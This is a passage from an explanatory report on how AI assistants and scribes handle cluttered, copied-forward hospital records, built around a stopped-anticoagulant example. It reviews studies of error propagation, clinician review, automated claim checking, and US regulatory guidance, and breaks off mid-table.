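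In BRIE, Cahoon and colleagues used the latest mention of each fact instead, though only to measure how far back a system has to search. Deleting all but the latest mention would keep the penicillin allergy within reach and preserve the August restart. But in the original example, it would also leave "on apixaban" dated October, seven months after the team stopped the drug.

BRIE's question-writing software handled repetition in a third way, by extracting dated facts and removing the redundant ones. In a sample of 25 patients, this cut the text from about 100,000 tokens to 33,000 on average. Its instructions were to keep both sides of a contradiction, which is a sensible safeguard, but also to keep facts that differ only in their dates and to give any undated statement the date of its note. Followed literally, these instructions would turn the eleven copies of "on apixaban" into a separate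 fact for each date, all later than the March decision.

A safer design might keep one copy of each passage and label it with the dates it first and last appeared and the number of notes that repeat it. The model's input would then show that "on apixaban" dates from February and that doctors had repeated it in the same words ever since. This seems feasible, since BRIE's software already finds every mention of a fact. The label would not show whether anyone had asked Mrs. Doyle about the drug in October, but it would give the doctor a reason to ask.

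None of these rules removes a statement that was false from the start. The "PE" that Hirschtick traced back nearly ten years is just two letters long, so TRACE would remove its later copies only where they were part of a longer copied passage. The first mention would stay either way, so a model could still conclude that the man had once had a blood clot in his lung.

The accuracy tests were unlikely to reveal problems with dates. Most of the 20 facts that Gemini extracted were lasting diagnoses, such as hepatitis C, or single events, such as the type of delivery, so it made little difference which copy TRACE kept. None of the 20 was a drug that the patient might have stopped taking.

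## What happens when assistants write into the record they read?

Deduplication would miss most of what an assistant adds, because it looks for matching text and a model usually writes in new words. Suppose Mrs. Doyle's cardiologist asks an assistant for a summary, and it includes the sentence "She takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation." He files the summary as a note. The next doctor's assistant now finds a twelfth note saying she takes apixaban, signed, recent and worded differently from the other eleven. The note looks like a separate observation, but it comes from the same February phrase.

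### Adding AI summaries to real charts

Liu and colleagues, who found that copied text barely changed later summaries, designed their experiment mainly to test what happens when models read AI-written text in the record. The 300 charts predate language models, so they contained no AI-written text until the researchers added it. The researchers compared each hospital course summary a model wrote from these charts with the doctor's own.

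Liu and colleagues added enough text to make up a chosen share, d, of the finished record. Adding x words to a record of W words gives a share of x/(W + x), so reaching d takes x = dW/(1 − d) words. At a share of 0.25, a 10,000-word record would gain about 3,333 words, split into about 17 notes of roughly 200 words each. At the highest share, 0.50, it would gain 10,000 words and double in length.

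They made several versions of each record, with insertions at the same points:

- AI summaries of the notes written up to that point, which the open model Qwen3.8-27B produced
- text copied from the patient's earlier notes, either problem lists and plans or random passages
- templated wording with no facts about the patient
- the copied problem lists and plans again, which Qwen had reworded while keeping the facts

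The last version separates the effect of an AI summary's wording from the effect of its content. The table shows how summaries by the main reader, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, changed when added text made up a quarter of the record. Both columns use the copied problem lists and plans as the baseline.

| Measure of the later summary | Reworded copies | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the doctor's summary (ROUGE-L, 0 to 100) | -0.07 | -0.66 |
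| Length, as a percentage of the doctor's summary | +2.4 points | +13.0 points |
| Number of claims | +0.8 | +4.1 |
| Share of claims that the doctor's summary supports | -0.8 points | -3.7 points |
| Accuracy rating by an LLM judge (1 to 5) | +0.06 | -0.11 |

Rewording had almost no effect, so the content of the AI summaries must explain most of the decline. The later summaries were longer and included more claims that the doctor had left out, probably because the AI notes were written under instructions to include supporting detail and so drew the reader's attention to minor details. The share of claims that contradicted the doctor's summary hardly changed. Many of the extra claims may be true, because a doctor's summary doesn't include everything.

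Word overlap fell by 0.35 points when AI summaries made up a tenth of the record and by 0.93 when they made up half. At half, the judge's accuracy rating was also 0.47 lower than for records with the same amount of randomly chosen copied text. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, about half as large as the normal variation between two runs of the same model. But it appeared in all seven models that read the records, which came from four open model families, and also when a second model wrote the AI notes. When Qwen read records containing its own notes, its summaries got worse by about as much as Gemma's.

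### Diagnostic overcall

The second part of the experiment concerned diagnostic overcall, in which a model records a possible diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support and that a clinician would have left out. Suppose Mrs. Doyle is tired after her bleed and keeps asking whether she has leukemia, so her doctor writes "leukemia unlikely" to record the answer. An assistant might turn this into "leukemia under consideration". The next assistant would then find a possible cancer in the record.

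To imitate this, Liu and colleagues picked a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's chart and had a model add it to one existing passage as "possible" or "suspected". Some of these diagnoses were related to the patient's main illness, meaning they were at least twice as common in patients with that illness as in others. Unrelated ones were less than half as common as usual. The control record contained the same passage, reworded by the same model without the planted diagnosis. A diagnosis counted as passed on if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the control.

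Gemma-4-26B-A4B passed on 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Across five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. When readers passed on a diagnosis, they almost always kept it as a possibility. They stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases.

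The models were instructed to hedge whatever the notes hedged, so a model that repeated "possible pneumonia" was summarizing its input faithfully. That may be why the two models rated most accurate on the original records passed on the most planted diagnoses, and the one rated least accurate passed on the fewest. With so few models, this is only a hint that better summarizers could be more likely to pass on planted diagnoses.

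The usual quality scores did not detect the effect of altering the records. In 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and control records, Liu and colleagues found only two statistically detectable changes, fewer than expected by chance alone.

A clinician on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. He agreed with the LLM judge in 22 pairs on whether the planted diagnosis had reached the later summary. He considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses real overcalls, because most of the others were reasonable given the chart. Seven of the 14 reached the later summary, and he thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs in which the judge had and had not found the diagnosis, so these figures do not estimate how often overcalls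 spread.

Nobody knows how often real assistants overcall, but *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It compares 62,811 sections of AI-drafted clinic notes with the versions doctors signed at a University of California health system. Where doctors reworded the draft, they added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

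Doctors therefore seem to find drafts too definite more often than too tentative, though they also hedge to protect themselves legally. However, the comparison covers only reworded sentences, so it would miss a doctor deleting the whole sentence that contained an invented diagnosis.

### How far the experiment applies

The records Liu and colleagues used each had at most about 32,000 tokens before they added text, far fewer than most ChatEHR queries involve. They tested open-weight models that they could run on their own computers, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently. The AI text was simulated, and no clinician edited it before it entered the record.

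In the experiment, each AI summary drew only on the original notes, not on earlier AI summaries. In a hospital, Tuesday's summary could draw on Monday's, and errors could build up in a way that the experiment cannot show. They might also fade if a doctor corrects them or the next model leaves them out.

### What repeated rewriting loses

Two of the same researchers had already studied what happens when a model rewrites notes and then rewrites its own versions. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models reword 4.6 million hospital notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The models reworded each note both whole and in pieces of about 150 words.

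For 25 of the notes, Gemini models split the original and reworded text into single facts and compared them. The table shows the share of original facts that survived the rewording and the share of facts in the reworded text that the original supported.

| Notes | Llama 3.1: facts kept | Llama 3.1: facts supported | Mistral: facts kept | Mistral: facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25, reworded whole | 59% | 90% | 81% | 97% |
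| Five notes over 2,000 words, reworded whole | 31% | 90% | 72% | 96% |
| The same five, reworded in pieces | 79% | 87% | 78% | 94% |

Rewording notes in pieces preserved many details but also produced more unsupported claims, because a model that sees only part of a note fills gaps with plausible guesses. In one reworded note, a likely stroke became a stroke confirmed by MRI. In another, a test of how the patient's blood carried iron became treatment with iron supplements.

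Despite the lost facts, software trained on the reworded notes predicted in-hospital deaths and readmissions about as well as software trained on the originals. But its F1 score for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail, fell by 4% to 10% when the model had reworded each note whole. Liu, Soni and Nguyen then fed each model its own output for five rounds. Readmission predictions stayed stable, but diagnosis coding got gradually worse.

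These results look worse than those of the loop experiment, in which rewording had almost no effect. But in that experiment the model reworded notes of only about 200 words, and the original text stayed in the record, so the reader could still find any lost detail. The rewording models here were also much weaker, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and date from 2024. Current assistants should lose less, but the gradual decline is a good reason to keep the original notes available to an assistant instead of letting it summarize summaries.

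### Do AI scribes make notes longer?

AI scribes, which turn a recording of a visit into a draft note, are probably the largest source of AI text in records. Most studies find that scribes save time but lengthen notes slightly. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* compared 92 clinicians' records from the three months before they got a scribe with the three months after. Time spent on notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment, while the average progress note grew 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters.

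*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a 2025 review of six studies, reports that entries grew by 30 to 50 words in some cases and by 542 characters in others. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarizes another study that also found longer notes.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Stanford's emergency department, where notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for how sick the patient was, the number of diagnoses and the doctor's usual habits. The study covered 10,344 visits, 18.2% of which involved a scribe. Doctors chose when to use the scribe and favored younger, healthier patients, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the two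 groups of patients. Emergency notes at Stanford are also very long, with a median of almost 9,000 characters, which leaves more room to cut.

A 5% increase is small compared with the 60% growth in Oregon's clinic notes over nine years, and some of the added text may be useful. Results from Inova suggest that scribes can also reduce copying, since a smaller share of AI-drafted notes there contained copied content. If Mrs. Doyle told her cardiologist that she stopped apixaban in March, a scribe could add a new, dated statement to the note, which copying forward would not do.

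Doctors kept most of the AI scribe's text in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study of 248 notes. They added a median of 50 words to a draft of 168 and deleted a median of zero. An assistant that later reads the signed note cannot tell which words the scribe wrote. However, Epic's logs count AI-generated characters, and Preiksaitis and colleagues used them to identify the scribe notes, so hospitals could in principle pass this information on to the assistant.

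### Errors that scribe users report

Physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes during a two-month pilot in 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report omissions in 18% of the notes and invented information in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe recorded information from the conversation wrongly or credited it to the wrong person. In 5.3%, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

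Several of these errors would mislead a later assistant in the same way as Mrs. Doyle's record. One draft listed an anxiety drug for the patient that was actually the spouse's. Another gave the day before the visit as the date the patient stopped a drug, though the patient had stopped it years earlier. The physicians had volunteered to try the tool and judged their own visits, usually within hours. They therefore remembered the conversations but may have been lenient.

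Routine feedback is much less complete. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 470 physicians at UCSF used a scribe for 50,123 visits but left written comments on only 467 of those visits. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned medication, such as wrong names or doses. Only 55 physicians commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments. A doctor who quietly fixes a wrong dose leaves no comment, so the feedback shows which errors occur but not how often.

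Researchers can count errors more consistently by giving several scribes the same conversations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Errors were concentrated in allergies, medication and invented details of the patient's identity. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where the doctor could not have examined the patient.

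The products had no access to a patient record. Access might have prevented some of the invented names and dates, and without those two types of error, the rate was 24.8%. The rate also depended heavily on how strict the checking was. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample of notes and changed only the instructions to the reviewing model, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

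In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe a Dutch scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error that would be obvious to any reader. A less obvious one appeared after a patient talked about past cancer treatment, when the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The cardiologists caught it, but if they had signed the note uncorrected, a later assistant would have found what looked like a specialist's recommendation.

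## Can clinicians and automated checks catch the errors?

The cardiologists who caught the false advice to continue chemotherapy had just spoken with the patient. A doctor who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar chart has much less to compare the answer with, so hospitals also link each claim to its source, check claims with software, and collect feedback from users. The table shows which errors each safeguard can catch. The last column covers false statements that a summary repeats accurately from a note, such as "Mrs. Doyle takes apixaban."

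| Safeguard | Hallucination | Inaccuracy | Omission | False note repeated accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician review | Yes, with careful checking | Yes, with careful checking | Sometimes, especially if the clinician knows the patient | Only by asking the patient or finding a conflicting entry |
| Source links | Yes, if the reader opens them | Yes, if the reader opens them | No | Rarely, because the source contains the same statement |
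| Automated claim checking | Usually, with false alarms | Usually, with false alarms | Rarely, unless it works from a list of facts | Only if it finds a conflicting entry |
| User feedback | If a user notices and reports it | If a user notices and reports it | If a user notices and reports it | Very rarely |

### Clinician review

Only a clinician can go beyond the record and ask Mrs. Doyle or her family what she takes. But review also depends on how carefully the clinician reads. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that time pressure and heavy workloads worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hospitals often adopt AI tools to lighten clinicians' work, and clinicians may check the output less carefully to keep their workload down.

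Residents at NYU Langone left more invented statements in the model's hospital course summaries than in the physicians'. William Small, who led the study, warns of automation bias in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. He wants clinicians to know what kinds of error a model makes and how convincing its text can be. But the residents did not know which summaries the model wrote, so trust in the model can't explain why they left more of its invented statements in. Its polished prose may have made them less careful.

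No published experiment seems to have planted errors in AI summaries of patient records and counted how many of them clinicians missed. The closest experiment used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which cites it, reports that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and that they caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Medical Economics, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that 75% of the 20 physicians believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspect that the physicians became less attentive because most of the drafts contained no error. If so, clinicians may check less carefully as assistants make fewer errors.

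An experiment on reading mammograms suggests that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

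In the other experiment, which NEJM Clinician summarizes, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training did not fully protect them, but the experiment had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

Omissions are harder to study, because a reviewer has to notice that something isn't there. In a small trial of *CARE*, software that flags possible omissions, three clinicians did 75 reviews of model-written summaries with the source text open. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the important omissions that a stronger model had identified. With flags, they or the software found 79.0%. Reviews took 11.4 minutes without flags and 11.3 minutes with them.

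That is a large gain, but the edited summaries may not have improved. Omissions fell by similar amounts with and without flags, according to an automated check, and clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates.

Outside experiments, many clinicians check only part of the text that AI drafts. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of healthcare professionals, users of generative AI reported checking 70% of this text on average. They checked less the more they trusted the tools, but users who had already seen errors checked more. Some may sensibly concentrate on risky passages such as doses, but readers can't tell from the survey whether partial checking is due to this or to complacency.

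Review can work well when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking such a note had usually heard the original words. With an unfamiliar chart, a clinician can come closest to this by reading the key notes before the summary. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that supports this order, in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. However, reading the notes first takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

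### Source links

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in a model's summary to the note it came from, as Scout does. This makes hallucinations and inaccuracies much easier to catch. If a summary puts Mrs. Doyle's gallbladder operation in 2019, a doctor can open the source note and see that it says 2009. Links don't help with omissions, because there is no claim to link. According to epocrates, physicians who gave feedback on Stanford's MedAgentBrief drafts reported no citation errors but often reported omissions.

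A link also can't show whether its source is true. Suppose one doctor asks in February whether Mrs. Doyle takes a blood thinner, and another asks in November. Both times the assistant answers that she takes apixaban and cites the latest cardiology note.

| | Source for February's answer | Source for November's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Atrial fibrillation, on apixaban" | "Atrial fibrillation, on apixaban" |
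| Type of note | Signed cardiology clinic note | Signed cardiology clinic note |
| Author | Her cardiologist | Her cardiologist |
| Date | February | October |
| How the text got there | The cardiologist recorded her current treatment | The cardiologist copied an earlier note |
| Is it true? | Yes | Probably not |

A doctor who opens the link sees only the first four rows. The October sentence may look like the better evidence, because a signed note from last month suggests a recent check. The doctor has used the link as intended and is now more confident in a wrong answer. A link to the first note containing the sentence would help, but the software would need copying logs or a comparison of the notes to find that note.

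A convincing source can mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw a model's answer with excerpts from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each excerpt supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

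In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the excerpts supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Physicians who thought at least one excerpt supported it kept their own in 8 of 23 (34.8%).

These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the excerpts themselves, so some may have found an excerpt convincing because they already leaned toward the model's answer. The excerpts also came from medical literature, not patient notes. The effect could still be at least as strong with copied text. A physician can sometimes dispute a model's interpretation of a textbook, but the October note does list apixaban as one of Mrs. Doyle's medications.

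### Automated claim checking

Duke used an LLM judge to check the claims in Scout's answers, and it flagged 51 errors in 70 outputs. Gao and colleagues then checked every claim for five patients by hand. The judge had passed 170 of the 187 claims, all correctly, and flagged the other 17, but the chart supported 11 of those. In these 11 cases, the judge had missed evidence that Scout cited correctly, treated a fair paraphrase as an error, or flagged the absence of information that nobody had asked for.

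The judge missed no errors in this sample, but about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. It is useful for choosing which outputs a person should read, but unreliable for estimating an error rate. The sample was small, and the judge was GPT-4.1, an older model.

Some of the real errors came from outdated notes. An automated check can catch an outdated statement if it finds the conflicting entry and gives that entry more weight. It would probably accept "on apixaban", because Mrs. Doyle's newer notes repeat the phrase.

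Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. Where researchers had compared LLM judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied a great deal between tasks. Judges may also favor longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. They can miss the same errors as the model they grade, so a hospital may do better with a judge from a different developer.

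### Why judges overlook omissions

A language model judge can look up a note's claims in the record, but it has nothing to look up when the note omits a fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, measured the effect of this problem on notes by AI scribes. The researchers took complete consultation notes and made copies with one error each. Of the 495 copies in the main test, 293 lacked one fact from the conversation and 202 had something added or changed. Eight versions of a judge then scored the notes against the transcripts.

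The main measure was how often the judge scored the altered copy lower than the complete note, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or changed content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

The task is harder still in practice, because a judge sees one note without a complete version beside it. The judge that best told the pairs apart flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting software optimize the prompt changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make them usefully better at picking out the incomplete ones.

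Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. One method did this in separate steps. It listed the facts without seeing the note, then flagged the note if a critical fact was missing. The other method used a single prompt for the whole procedure and let the model reason at greater length.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
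|---|---|---|
| Best judge without a list | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If 200 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the separate steps would flag about 49 of them, plus 22 complete notes. The single prompt would flag about 74, plus 50 complete notes. The single prompt costs about five cents a note, roughly a tenth as much as the separate steps, but it returns only a score, while the separate steps identify the missing fact. Both methods miss most omissions, and they almost never catch one if the note mentions the same fact elsewhere.

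Listing the facts is much harder for a chart than for a conversation. The transcripts yielded about 39 facts each, while a long record could yield thousands, many of them repeated. *CARE* scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then flags enough sentences to miss no more than 15% of the omissions on average. For short radiology reports, that meant flagging about two sentences. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it meant flagging 236 of the 359 sentences in the average source, or about two-thirds, so a doctor might as well read all the notes. In records with a lot of copied-forward text, about 19% of the flagged sentences repeated others already flagged.

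A list of facts can also contain errors from the record. If the software put "takes apixaban" on Mrs. Doyle's list, it could flag a correct summary for leaving the drug out, and a doctor who trusted the flag might add it back.

### User feedback

Clinicians who use an assistant every day could report far more errors than a team of reviewers, but few do so. Shah and colleagues found that only about 5% of ChatEHR users left any feedback. During Scout's pilot, users rated 277 of 6,641 answers (4.2%), and 62.5% of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied an assistant built into an academic medical center's EHR. It was probably ChatEHR, since all the researchers work at Stanford. Clinicians gave a thumbs up or down to 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while nurses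 rated it more often.

User feedback doesn't directly measure accuracy, because it depends on what users notice and want. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Some physicians complained of false information or missing details, but the nurse practitioners may have needed less detail. A doctor who mistakenly believes that Mrs. Doyle takes apixaban also has no reason to reject an answer that says she does.

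Unell and colleagues tried to get more out of these sparse ratings with a model that predicts, before the assistant writes anything, which answers clinicians will reject. It uses the wording of the question, the clinician's role and department, and which language model will answer. They tested it on 427 rated answers from 19 weeks, of which clinicians had rejected 168. Its AUROC was 0.719, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen rejected answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time. Using only the wording of the question, the AUROC was 0.618.

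How useful the model is depends on the threshold a hospital sets. At a strict setting, it flagged 25 answers, 22 of which clinicians had rejected, but missed the other 146 rejections. At a loose setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 answers that clinicians had accepted. A hospital could use it to decide which questions get an extra automated check. But the model's input doesn't include the answer or the chart, so it can't identify whether a particular answer is wrong.

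### Two defects in Scout

Duke found two defects in Scout that show why a hospital needs both software tests and human reviewers. Yeh and colleagues describe both.

During testing in May 2026, the team found that one of Scout's search components could occasionally fail after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked that it had evidence only once, when the component finished its turn. If the evidence was lost after that, Scout could in principle write an answer without any, even though it is meant to cite a source for every claim.

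The team moved the check to the moment just before Scout writes its answer, so it now runs even if an earlier step has failed. It also added two automated tests that run before each release to confirm that Scout can't answer without evidence. The incident led Duke to build an error-reporting form into Scout, because sorting informal messages took too long as use grew.

The other defect was harder to see. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a task that drafts discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. Suppose a note contains "metoprolol 50 mg twice daily, 100 mg in total". A model that mistook the total for a third dose would report 200 mg a day, which most readers would not question because it is a believable dose. Yeh and colleagues report that only reviewers familiar with how clinicians write notes could spot such errors.

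Duke changed the task so that the model copies medication information word for word and does not calculate doses. By June, the team had added the same rule to Scout's general instructions, which apply to every user. No wrong dose reached a patient's chart, because the clinicians found the problem before anyone used the task in care. The rule removes the arithmetic errors, but it also makes Scout repeat wrong medication entries, including "on apixaban", exactly as they appear in the note.

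## What do regulators, accreditors and hospitals require?

Duke banned dose calculations in Scout on its own initiative. Regulators and accreditors have published a lot about copied notes and medical AI, but much of it is voluntary, and none of it seems to require anyone to test an assistant on cluttered charts. Most of the advice on copying predates assistants, while the rules on assistants generally assume the record is reliable.

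### Advice on copying

The main advice comes from the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety's *Health IT Safe Practices* (2016). ECRI Institute had brought together clinicians, software vendors and safety specialists, who agreed on four recommendations:

- Make copied text easy to identify.
- Make its provenance readily available.
- Train staff to copy safely.
- Monitor and measure copying regularly.

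The group suggested that software could show copied text in another color, or tag each pasted passage with its original author, date and care setting. An assistant could also use these tags if the hospital sent them with the text. The group did not consider this use because it left "data mining errors" out of its scope. It also rejected a ban on copying, partly because the function is part of the computer's operating system and is hard to switch off.

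The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, then watched doctors and nurses work in a military EHR and interviewed them about copying. In *Examining the 'Copy and Paste' Function in the Use of Electronic Health Records*, Lowry, Ramaiah and colleagues (2017) recommend that software record a "chain of custody" for copied text but show it only on request, because constant display could overwhelm clinicians. They would block copying for dates and in blood bank systems. But for medicines entered as free text, they consider copying a drug and its dose safer than picking from a drop-down menu, where people often select the wrong line.

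The NIST study supports ECRI Institute's recommendations, but it isn't independent evidence for them. Two of its authors worked at ECRI Institute, and the small sample was meant only to validate earlier work. Neither organization can require hospitals or vendors to do anything.

The Joint Commission has more influence because it accredits hospitals, but its *Preventing copy-and-paste errors in EHRs* is a list of actions "to consider". Some of them address errors in the notes. Hospitals should tell authors when their notes are inaccurate or overly redundant, and should review every case of possible error or misuse from copying. They could also make the accuracy of notes part of each clinician's regular evaluation. If a hospital followed this advice, somebody might tell Mrs. Doyle's cardiologist about the October note. The advice doesn't cover the other authors' notes that repeat the phrase.

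### What Medicare does about cloned notes

Medicare can refuse to pay for a visit if the note looks copied. Its contractors call such notes "cloned", but their definitions differ. CGS Administrators' *Electronic Medical Record Tips* (2012) defines cloning as identical documentation for different patients. Palmetto GBA's *Medical Record Cloning* also includes notes that describe the same problem and treatment for one patient at every encounter. Both contractors deny payment for cloned documentation, and CGS also recovers money already paid.

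The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses a broader definition. RACmonitor's *The Dangers of Cloning Around* quotes the definition as covering entries "exactly alike or similar to" others in the same patient's record or another patient's. Taken literally, that would include a large share of the progress notes in American hospitals. CMS accepts that copying can be appropriate, but RACmonitor's *Copying and Pasting* criticizes it for never defining the "illegitimate" kind.

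CMS's *Ensuring Proper Use of Electronic Health Record Features and Capabilities* recommends that hospitals require clinicians to edit copied text for the current visit and attribute it to its source. It also recommends that EHRs record how each entry was made, "if possible". Epic's logs already record much of this information, and Stanford's TRACE software depends on them. Certified EHRs must keep a tamper-resistant audit log of who changed the record and when, but that log is not a record of where each sentence came from.

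All of this protects Medicare's money more than the accuracy of the chart. A contractor who denied payment for Mrs. Doyle's October visit would leave the note unchanged. CMS's fact sheet *Documentation Integrity in Electronic Health Records* recommends correcting known errors promptly, but following it is voluntary.

American patients have a stronger tool in HIPAA, the federal privacy law. Mrs. Doyle can ask a hospital to amend an inaccurate record, and the hospital must respond, though it can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete. The amendment is usually added separately and linked to the original note, so the old sentence stays. An assistant that retrieved the October note without the linked amendment would still read "on apixaban".

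### The FDA and the independent review test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

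Decision support software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a medical device. It must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

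An assistant that advised against the clot-dissolving drug and linked to Mrs. Doyle's October note could well meet the fourth criterion. The criterion concerns whether a doctor can see the basis for the advice. It doesn't require anyone to show that the basis is true.

The part of the guidance most relevant to bad notes covers what the software should disclose. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, this includes relevant information about the patient and the "knowns/unknowns". Software can easily report a missing laboratory value as an unknown. The age of a copied phrase is also an unknown, but software can disclose it only after detecting that the phrase was copied. Developers have long found the disclosure criterion hard to apply. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the disclosures in the 2022 version as "virtually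 impossible to meet".

A plain summary tool probably falls outside the FDA's control. An FDA presentation lists electronic patient records, and software that only stores or displays data, among the exclusions. The Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, an industry group, makes a similar distinction in its *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), which says tools whose makers claim they "recommend" are more likely to count as decision support than tools that display or organize information. But the exclusion for patient records does not cover software that interprets them for diagnosis or treatment, and a model that selects the important notes from 400 is arguably doing that.

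The 2026 version is also more lenient toward software that makes recommendations. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate. The agency does not define "clinically appropriate". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example close to what assistants do, in which software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software intended for patients or caregivers, so a chatbot that Mrs. Doyle used herself could still be a device.

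The FDA may add rules for generative AI medical devices. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed scale, which rates a device by how independently it acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether some devices should have to pass tests of competence at their clinical tasks. Such tests could include cluttered charts, or they could resemble the exam questions on which models already do well.

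By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but had not proposed a rule. It also has less general guidance on testing than before, because it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on January 7, 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

### Other rules on assistants

The non-FDA rules that might apply to an assistant differ in who must follow them and whether they cover a tool that only summarizes.

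| Rule | What it involves | Status | Does it reach a plain summary tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
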